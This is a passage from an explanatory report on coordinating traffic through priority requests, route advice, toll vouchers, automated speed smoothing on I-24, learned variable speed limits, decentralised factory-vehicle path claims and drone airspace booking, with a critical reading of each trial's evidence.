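Giving vehicles priority at traffic lights is worthwhile when few of them request it. Suppose an intersection holds a green light for 5 extra seconds so that a bus carrying 40 people avoids a 30-second red. The passengers save a total of 1,200 seconds, while ten drivers on the cross street lose a total of 50. The benefit disappears if every car can request priority for free, so cities have to limit who can request it or charge for it.

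Surtrac's developers were working on bus priority in 2013, and *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* describes later research on connecting the system to short-range vehicle radio. Surtrac already computes the delay that each order of vehicle clusters would cause, so it could weight a bus by its number of passengers instead of always letting it through.

### Route advice in Amsterdam

Drivers decide whether to follow route advice. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) describes a phone app called Superroute, which drivers around Amsterdam used for most of 2015. The app offered up to three routes and updated its advice every three minutes during the trip. It tracked each route's spare capacity and the advice already given to other users. If a route was likely to fill up, the app could suggest another that took up to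 three minutes longer.

The app thus worked somewhat like a booking ledger that accepts every booking, and it used its past advice in place of drivers' declared intentions. Compliance with the advice is therefore especially important, because every driver who ignores it also makes the record wrong.

Almost 20,000 people used the app at least once, and 15% of them used it at least weekly. On about 88% of trips, users only looked up advice before leaving, so Wilmink and colleagues couldn't check which way they went. Of the 15,577 trips the researchers could check, drivers followed the advised route completely on about a fifth and closely enough to count as compliant on about half.

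That half includes drivers who would have gone the same way without the app, since nobody knew their usual routes. In a survey, 41% of frequent users said the app usually made them change their route, and only 14% said it usually made them change their departure time. This is a problem for the advance-booking systems tested in simulation, which saved time mostly by delaying departures.

The trial had no measurable effect on traffic. The app handled at most a few thousand trips a day across a whole region, while congestion was rising because the economy was recovering. Wilmink and colleagues therefore used a traffic model to estimate the potential effect. If 10% of all drivers used such advice, delays would fall by 2.4% to 3.4%, and at 90% by 21% to 31%. The model assumed that every user followed the advice, but only half did in the trial. The evaluators also belonged to the consortium that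 built the app.

A sister app for concerts and other events let visitors book a parking space in advance. Of survey respondents, 52% had chosen a different car park because of the app, but only 28% had chosen a different route. Drivers who follow parking advice get a space, while taking a slightly slower road mostly benefits other people.

### A free tunnel in Antwerp

SOCRATES 2.0, a European project, brought road authorities together with companies such as BMW, TomTom and HERE. NDW, a Dutch traffic-data organisation, describes three levels of cooperation. Partners can share data, work from the same picture of the traffic, or coordinate the services they offer to drivers.

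In Amsterdam, the partners wanted to use a shared forecast to reroute drivers while traffic was still moving. Existing measures rerouted traffic only after a jam had formed, according to Huisken (2020) of the Dutch road agency Rijkswaterstaat. Connected Automated Driving's *European project ‘SOCRATES 2.0’ launched pilot site with improved navigation service* gives December 2019 to summer 2020 as the planned trial period, so the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through.

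The Antwerp pilot used toll vouchers to steer drivers away from the crowded Kennedy tunnel under the river Scheldt. The Liefkenshoek tunnel, also under the Scheldt, serves much of the same traffic but charges a toll. When the traffic manager switched the scheme on, the navigation app Flitsmeister looked for users whose route led through the Kennedy tunnel. If the Liefkenshoek tunnel wouldn't take much longer, the app offered them a voucher for a free passage.

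The company Be-Mobile provided the service, which reached almost 8,000 users. For every 100 trips through the Kennedy tunnel, drivers received 78 offers, accepted about 69 and then avoided the tunnel about 47 times. Drivers were less likely to keep their promise when the toll tunnel was slower, but many still did.

These figures don't show how many drivers changed tunnels because of the voucher, because they include no comparison with similar drivers who got no offer. Some would have avoided the Kennedy tunnel anyway, particularly when the toll tunnel was faster. A driver who preferred the toll tunnel could also get a free trip by requesting a route that led through the Kennedy tunnel, and would then count as diverted. Be-Mobile hopes that road authorities will pay it for results like these, so it has an interest in a high figure.

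The voucher is still cheaper than cutting the toll for everyone, and the operator can limit how many it hands out. Its effect depends on how many drivers use the app. Be-Mobile calculates that reaching 5% of the Kennedy tunnel's traffic would divert about 2.5% of the tunnel's traffic. That could be too optimistic, because other drivers may fill the space. In the two-route example, moving 2.5% of the cars off Route A at the user equilibrium would make it 0.4 minutes faster, and drivers on Route B would switch until that advantage disappeared.

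The companies' cooperation was also limited. During events at Amsterdam's Johan Cruijff Arena, the city's control centre could send navigation companies a recommended car park and a route to it. Be-Mobile adopted the recommended car park but not the route, because its app calculated the fastest route itself.

It isn't clear how many people took part in SOCRATES 2.0. NDW reports 9,000 road users in four cities, while ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, reports more than 20,000.

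### How many drivers will take a slower road?

Most route advice comes without a voucher. Vosough and Roncoli (2024) list eight studies, published between 2012 and 2023, in which fewer drivers followed advice the more time it added to their trips. This limits how far an operator can move traffic towards the system optimum through advice alone.

*Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* (2019) estimates, using a model of a large real road network, that total travel time would fall by 3.6% if everyone followed social routing advice. To get half of that saving, about 30% of travellers would have to be willing to take a detour. A field experiment suggested that only a minority would follow such advice.

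Half of 3.6% is 1.8%, or about 22 seconds on a 20-minute trip. This is far less than the 10% to 30% that Wilmink and colleagues cite from earlier theoretical work, and close to what Kosay and colleagues found possible in their model of Sioux Falls. The potential varies widely between networks, so a city should estimate its own before paying for an app.

The burden also falls unevenly. The fewer drivers comply, the longer the detours the willing ones have to take to make up for the rest. Longer detours put people off, so a scheme that starts with few volunteers may lose some of them. Hoffmann and colleagues' rotation, in which drivers take turns on the slower route, would spread the burden only if drivers accepted their turns.

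### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

Automated cars can follow instructions more reliably than drivers can. In an experiment near Nashville, Tennessee, researchers sent them target speeds instead of routes to smooth stop-and-go waves. Even without an accident or a narrow road, these waves can form when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and so on until cars far behind have to stop. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test on a circular track, where a single controlled car among 20 human drivers was enough to smooth the waves away.

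The Nashville experiment ran from November 14 to 18, 2022, with 100 Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. A trained driver steered each car, and the experimental software controlled only the speed.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes how a central program called the Speed Planner collected live traffic data from commercial providers and from the 100 cars, and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A controller in the car combined this target with data from the car's own sensors and overrode the factory cruise control. The car could therefore slow down before its driver saw the jam, and leave a gap that absorbed the braking ahead.

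The drivers went around in loops to keep enough controlled cars on the road at once. The original plan was a single loop of about 34 minutes, but this would have sent 176 extra cars an hour through the traffic lights at each end. At one of those lights, 355 cars an hour already made the left turn that the extra cars would need to make. Ameli and colleagues expected the extra cars to cause a long queue, so the organisers split the fleet between two overlapping loops.

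On a 4.2-mile stretch of road, 276 cameras on tall poles recorded every vehicle. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) used the recordings to show that one controlled car in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed and the speed differences between vehicles. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* concludes that automated cars can smooth traffic waves when they make up about 5% of traffic.

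*Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, a project member's web page, reports that traffic density fell by 8% overall. That result is harder to interpret because density, the number of cars on each mile of road, falls when cars move faster but also when fewer people drive that morning. Smoother traffic is the better-supported result, and it reduces fuel use and hard braking even if nobody arrives sooner. Ameli and colleagues call the analyses of the wider effect on traffic preliminary.

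The 5% threshold is far below the 90% share of automated vehicles that Dresner and Stone's mixed intersections need before they offer much benefit. A car that slows down early makes the drivers behind it slow down too, so they take part without any equipment, but at an intersection a human driver in the next lane can still be in the way.

### Speed limits that look one sign ahead

Machine-learning software now sets the variable speed limits on the same motorway. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed the software, describe 67 overhead signs along 17 miles, about half a mile apart. Since March 8, 2024, the software has chosen a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each sign every 30 seconds.

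The software sets the limits in order, starting with the sign furthest down the road. For each sign, it uses the limit chosen for the next sign down the road, along with speeds and occupancy from nearby radar sensors. If a sign at the tail of a jam shows 30, the signs before it can show 60, 50 and 40, so that drivers slow down in steps. Surtrac passes information in the opposite direction, because traffic lights are timed for the cars coming towards them, while speed signs warn drivers about the road ahead.

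The software learned in a simulation with eight signs, where it earned high scores for slowing traffic smoothly, setting realistic limits in jams and setting high limits on a clear road. Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although a driver who obeys also slows those behind.

Fixed rules check every speed limit the learned software chooses. For example, the limit may not drop by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. According to the study, the rules left the software's choice unchanged up to 98% of the time. That figure excludes signs with a lower maximum limit than the rest, where the rules override the software whenever the road is clear. With those signs included, the figure was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound.

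To test the warnings, Zhang and colleagues simulated drivers moving through traffic recorded on 15 mornings in June 2024. A warning succeeded if a sign showed 30 mph to a driver who would drop below that speed before the next sign. The learned software succeeded 88.6% of the time, and the simpler program it had replaced would have succeeded 74.4% of the time. Both gave false warnings in under 2% of cases.

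These figures come from the motorway's cameras. When the researchers instead judged the learned software by the coarser radar data it uses to make decisions, its success rate rose to 98%. Testing a system with its own sensors overstates its performance, because slow traffic that the sensors miss doesn't count against it. The same problem could affect the queue lengths in the 2016 Pittsburgh test.

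The learned software also reacted to unexpected jams in under a minute on average, while the older program took just over two minutes and the traffic control centre took more than nine minutes to log them. Some of the centre's staff now treat a sudden change in the signs as an alarm.

It is less certain whether the signs prevent crashes. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before variable limits started in June 2023 with the year after.

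| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While limits were reduced | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

For the year before, the researchers worked out when the signs would have lowered the limit. Their headline figure is a 26% reduction in crashes, apparently the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. This assumes that crashes in slow traffic would also have become more common without the signs. That is possible, but the total number of crashes hardly changed. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per car fell by about 5%.

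The halving of secondary crashes, which result from an earlier one, is more convincing, because these are the crashes an early warning should prevent. But the older program ran the signs for more than eight months of that year, so the table can't show what the learned software added.

Variable speed limits can also clear jams, at least for a while. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system on 14 km of the Dutch A12 motorway that modelled how waves travel through traffic and, when active, resolved nearly 80% of them.

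### Forecasts, priority and bookings

Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts and the advice or speed limits based on them. The strongest results come from systems that don't need drivers to choose to cooperate. Surtrac sends its forecasts to traffic lights, which people already obey, and the controlled cars on I-24 slowed the traffic behind them whether or not those drivers knew about the experiment. Route advice, which drivers can ignore, has not yet measurably changed traffic in Amsterdam. Priority requests have a standard format and a clear use for buses and ambulances, but they only reorder the queue at one light and don't reserve a route.

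No autonomous vehicle in these trials booked a route or a crossing from the infrastructure. Drivers have booked entry to the Dapeng Peninsula and to Arches, and Amsterdam's concert visitors could book a parking space, but people made those bookings, and anyone past the gate could use the road. The automated cars that did book crossings were in tests with only a few vehicles. The cars on I-24 had most of the equipment needed for booking, including a radio link, a central planner and software that could hold a set speed. However, they received target speeds and had no exclusive claim to any part of the road.

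Equipment is one reason for the gap. Pittsburgh connected its lights by fibre-optic cable and radio, the Dutch and Belgian trials used ordinary phones, and the I-24 cars used the mobile network. None of them required cars with V2X radio, which booked junctions would probably need. That radio is still rare in new cars, even in China, which has thousands of smart roadside units. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Transportation set out its plan to speed up V2X deployment. Traficom's *NordicWay3 Evaluation Results* (2024) covers technical performance, driver behaviour and economic effects in coordinated pilots of connected-vehicle services in Finland, Norway and Sweden.

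## Where do vehicles already travel only on booked paths?

Unlike the cars in those trials, some factory vehicles and delivery drones already reserve the space ahead of them before moving into it, and stay where they are if they can't.

### Claiming the factory floor

Egemin, a Belgian company, makes automatic guided vehicles, which carry loads around factories and warehouses without a driver. They follow fixed paths divided into segments of three to five metres and can stop at the end of each segment. Traditionally, a single server controlled every vehicle in a building. It planned their jobs and routes and projected each vehicle's outline along its path. Where several projections overlapped, it let only one vehicle proceed.

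Between 2004 and 2007, Egemin and researchers at KU Leuven developed a system that moved these decisions into the vehicles. *Decentralized Control of E'GV Transportation Systems* (Weyns, Schelfthout and colleagues, 2005) describes an early version. A vehicle agent first marks the floor area that its vehicle will cover on the next stretch of path. It then requests permission from every vehicle near enough to need some of the same floor. If they all grant it, the vehicle drives the stretch and removes its marks. If any permission is missing, it waits, so a lost message has the same effect as a refusal.

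The vehicles regularly exchange their positions and the lengths of their claims, so each one can determine whose permission it needs. In a fleet of 30, asking all the others would take 58 messages for each new stretch, while asking only the nearest four takes eight. The difference matters because all the messages share one radio network.

The vehicles also mark congested segments with a penalty, which fades like the bookings in the ant-based road design. These marks only influence route choice, unlike claims on the floor, which are binding.

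### Waiting for each other forever

Permissions prevent collisions but not deadlock, in which vehicles block each other and none can move. Guided vehicles are prone to deadlock because they can't leave their paths.

If two vehicles enter a narrow aisle from opposite ends and claim one segment at a time, each gets every segment it requests until they meet in the middle and block each other. Claiming the whole aisle before entering prevents this. In a 30-metre aisle, with vehicles travelling at 1 metre per second, the second vehicle may have to wait half a minute at the entrance, but it can still get through. A similar rule limits the number of vehicles in a critical area and makes the others wait outside.

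These rules don't cover every case. Four vehicles driving around a block of shelves, one on each side, can each need the segment that the next one occupies. No aisle has two-way traffic, so no vehicle has to lock one, but all four are stuck. A server that tracks the whole floor could hold back the fourth vehicle before it closes the circle, but a vehicle that has data only on its neighbours might not detect the problem in time.

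Weyns and colleagues considered their deadlock rules only a partial solution. They were studying two additions: a supervising program that monitors all the vehicles and a way for vehicles to warn each other of deadlocks.

### What Egemin gained and lost

Weyns and Oquendo describe Egemin's central control as reliable and easy to diagnose, because every decision passed through one computer. Engineers could also tune that computer for each customer. But it followed rigid schedules and changed a plan only in exceptional cases, such as a breakdown. Customers wanted a vehicle to be able to switch to a better job on the way, or to work near a charger when its battery was low. They also wanted to take vehicles out for maintenance without disturbing the rest.

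Decentralised control makes these changes easier because there is no master plan to update. But the vehicles need more elaborate coordination and more radio traffic, errors are harder for engineers to trace, and an agent with information only about its surroundings can make poor choices for the building as a whole.

In the 2005 work, two real vehicles avoided each other on an industrial test site, and larger numbers did so in simulation. These results show that the path claims work, but not that the new system moves more loads, so its comparison with the server rests mostly on engineering judgement.

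### Booking a piece of sky

A factory owner can choose the software for every vehicle, but drone companies compete. In the United States, each company uses a service provider, and the providers exchange flight plans under a common standard, F3548, published by the standards organisation ASTM (2022). Engineers call this arrangement unmanned traffic management, or UTM.

A drone operator chooses an area and a time slot. The operator's provider turns these into one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, and checks a shared directory for other flights nearby. If a block overlaps one that another operator has already claimed, the drone's operator changes the route or the departure time. Once no overlap remains, the provider files the plan and the drone can take off. The provider warns others if the drone strays from its plan.

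According to GlobalSpec's summary, the standard lets the regulator decide which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap, and operators may join voluntarily or because the regulator requires it. Where the regulator allows overlaps, for example between hobby pilots who can see their drones, a filed plan only states where the operator intends to fly. NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* describes cases where two operators can negotiate an overlap instead of replanning.

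### Eight thousand deliveries near Dallas

In July 2024, the FAA (2024), the US aviation regulator, authorised Zipline and Wing to deliver packages by drone in the same airspace around Dallas. It was the first time several commercial drone operators had received such permission. Wing (2025) and another delivery company, Flytrex, began coordinating daily flights there in May 2025.

Flytrex reports that it and Wing made about 8,000 drone deliveries in overlapping airspace at two locations in January and February 2026, with no conflicts (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). At one location, Wing's base was only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations.

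That is roughly 13 flights an hour at each location, assuming a ten-hour day. The result shows that competitors can share bookings in routine service, but it doesn't test how the system performs in crowded airspace. The figures also don't include how often a drone had to wait or take a longer route to avoid a conflict.

The FAA proposed general rules for such flights in August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months to finish them. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before the deadline.

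Under the proposal described in the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need approval for each area where they fly and would have to estimate their number of daily flights. Data service providers would keep the drones apart, and a company could be its own provider. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* adds that the providers would need FAA certification and would monitor whether drones kept to their plans.

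Aircraft with pilots would remain outside the booking system, which the pilots' association EAA calls "strictly a drone-to-drone service" (General Aviation News, 2025). Drones would give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, but in some areas an aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to give way to drones. That rule would be difficult to follow because a small drone is hard to see from a cockpit. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on the question.

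### Why it pays to file early

The shared directory accepts drone flights first come, first served. A company delivering next-day parcels can file hours ahead, while one delivering hot meals has to wait for the order. At an intersection, cars can request a slot only as they approach, so none can apply much earlier than the others.

*Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, by Evans, Egorov and Munn, simulates two delivery companies with warehouses 12 km apart and customers in the same area. One filed its flight plans up to 30 minutes before departure and the other filed at departure. Whoever filed later had to delay take-off until the route was free.

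When each company made 25 requests an hour, the two companies' average delays never differed by more than nine seconds. At 250 requests an hour each, the company that filed early waited just over 30 minutes on average, and the other waited more than 1 hour 45 minutes. A company flying alone at that rate waited about 6 minutes. Both delays were long partly because so many drones left from the same warehouse. In a similar simulation of air taxis using seven landing sites, the company that filed early waited about 1 minute and the other more than 20 minutes.

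Even the lightest simulated traffic, 50 flights an hour for the two companies combined, was nearly four times the Dallas average. The Dallas companies may therefore have avoided conflicts without facing the fairness problem.

Evans and colleagues measure fairness by dividing the geometric mean of the companies' delay costs by the ordinary average. With two companies whose delay costs are P₁ and P₂,

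fairness = √(P₁ × P₂) ÷ ((P₁ + P₂) ÷ 2)

The score is 1 when the costs are equal and falls towards 0 as they diverge. If cost is measured in minutes of delay, delays of 30 and 105 minutes give a score of 0.83. Evans and colleagues instead make the cost of delays above five minutes rise with roughly the square of the delay, which brings the score below 0.6.

The score compares the delays with each other, so it can fall even when they are all short. With 25 requests an hour, it fell by up to 30%, though nobody waited more than a few seconds. A regulator that relied on it alone might fix a problem that no customer would notice.

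One proposal is to limit how early a filing can earn priority. With a five-minute limit, a plan filed half an hour before departure would rank as if the company had filed it five minutes before. Air traffic controllers already do something similar, fixing an airliner's landing time only when it comes within a set distance or time of the airport. In the simulation with 250 requests an hour, fairness dropped sharply only when one company filed more than 250 seconds ahead, so a limit of about four minutes would have prevented most of that drop.

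A limit that short would leave operators little time to change a plan before take-off. The right limit also depends on traffic, so a national one might not suit some places. European guidance lets local authorities decide how long before take-off an operator may apply.

### Why it pays to claim too much

First-filed priority also encourages operators to make large claims, because claims are free and a large one saves them from having to file again if the wind slows the drone.

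Suppose a drone flies 6 km at 20 metres per second, which takes five minutes. If the operator books the whole route for the whole flight, no other drone can use any of it for five minutes. If the operator books it in ten parts, the drone needs each part for 30 seconds. With a margin of 15 seconds before and after, each part is closed to others for one minute, so up to five times as many drones could use it.

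CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* describes live flights used to examine the effects of splitting airspace claims into smaller ones and of giving some flights priority. Regulators could require splitting or limit the size of each claim.

Compliance checks discourage claims that are too small, because a provider can detect a drone that leaves its claimed airspace, but they don't discourage oversized claims, since a drone in the middle of a huge claim still complies. Even the checks for straying drones were incomplete when the FAA tested the standard, and its *UFT Final Report* lists monitoring compliance across many flights among the remaining gaps.

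Operators also need a reason to give back claims they no longer need. Evans and colleagues recount that US airlines once lost their landing slots when they reported a delay, so they stopped reporting delays and cancellations. The problem eased when new rules let an airline keep the slot for another of its flights.

### Forty flights at once

Even operators who file at the same time may not have equal chances. To file a plan, a provider has to prove that it has checked the latest version of the shared record. If another provider files a flight in the same area during the check, the first provider has to start again.

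Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated an authority closing some airspace, which forced 40 planned flights to change at once. Two providers handled the flights, and each gave up on a plan after five failed attempts. When all 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds, 95% of the checks finished within about half a minute.

In the same scenario, a drone that had strayed from its plan had 60 seconds to file a new one before it had to declare an emergency procedure and perhaps cut its flight short. The check alone could take half of that time, not counting the time needed to compute a new route.

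By a rough calculation, a faster connection makes repeated failures much less likely. Suppose other filings arrive at random at the same rate, 40 in 30 seconds, and all affect the same area. A provider that needs one second per check has a 26% chance of finishing before the record changes, and a 22% chance of failing five times in a row. If it needs half a second, its chance of failing five times in a row is only 3%.

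Jessen found this advantage in the simulation, where one provider's flight lost every time to the other's. As Jessen slowed the rival's connection, the losing flight won more often. Companies could therefore compete by moving their computers closer to the directory, and a cyberattack on one provider would help the others. Jessen recommends some form of coordination or priority for urgent changes. Collecting requests for a short period, as the one-second auctions at intersections do, would also remove most of the advantage of being a fraction of a second faster.

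### Buying corridors in advance

Regulators can also divide the sky into fixed corridors and sell time on them. Shenzhen has more than 1,000 approved drone delivery routes, and operators need an authorisation for a time window before each flight, according to Ding, Zhao and Yao (2026), in *Stochastic Corridor–Time Network Capacity Planning for Low-Altitude Airspace Systems*. They say operators buy these authorisations before knowing their demand and usually get no refund for unused ones. Hoarding these slots is therefore expensive, unlike hoarding the free road slots, but a company gains nothing by returning a slot it has paid for and can't use.

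The difficult decision is how much corridor capacity to buy. Suppose a company serves two districts that together need 30 flights an hour. One needs 20 and the other 10, but either could be the busier one. If each district has its own corridor, the company has to book 20 flights an hour on each, or 40 in total. If drones can reach both districts by either corridor, 30 are enough.

In computer experiments by Ding and colleagues, companies that could choose from only a limited set of routes spent 26% to 67% more on reservations than companies with full flexibility. Some of that gap may come from the planning method, since the program considered fewer routes for the limited companies. Companies that ignored uncertainty about demand lost 16.5% to 21.5% of the attainable profit.

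In the Shenzhen case study, the best plans concentrated reservations on a few central corridors, and changes in price or demand affected the amount reserved more than the location. The model has only one buyer. If several companies were buying, they would be most likely to outbid or shut out each other on those corridors.

### What a street doesn't have

Binding claims work on a factory floor, and so far between drones, because the setting makes a claim hard to ignore.

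| Condition | Guided vehicles in a factory | Delivery drones | Cars on a public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All the guided vehicles | All the drones of participating operators, but not aircraft with pilots | Few cars can send a request at all |
| Who controls entry | The owner of the building | The operator, which must resolve known conflicts before take-off | Usually nobody, since cars join from side streets and driveways |
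| Who can enforce claims | The owner, who chooses the software | The regulator, which approves operators and their providers | Police and road authorities, mostly after the event |
| Where a vehicle waits | At the end of a segment | On the ground | At home, or in a queue that may block others |

Getting everyone to book is the hardest condition to meet on a street. Cars without a booking can take slots that others have booked, as Claes and Holvoet warned, and pedestrians and cyclists will never book. Drones avoid most of this problem by flying below 400 feet, where few other aircraft go. They still have to detect and avoid any other aircraft they meet, because the bookings give no protection against them.

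Road regulators deal with millions of drivers, whereas an aviation regulator can withhold approval from a company. California did something similar in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Fining a driver who takes someone else's slot may deter other drivers, but it doesn't give the slot back. A barrier would keep the driver out, which is why bridges, tunnels and car parks suit binding bookings better than ordinary streets do.

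It also matters where a vehicle can wait. A warehouse vehicle without a claim can stop for a minute with little disruption, and a drone can wait on the ground without using airspace. A car on the road has no such place to wait, which is why Menelaou and colleagues' ledger books the whole trip before departure. Drones in the air have the same problem, and in Jessen's simulation they had 60 seconds to find a new plan.
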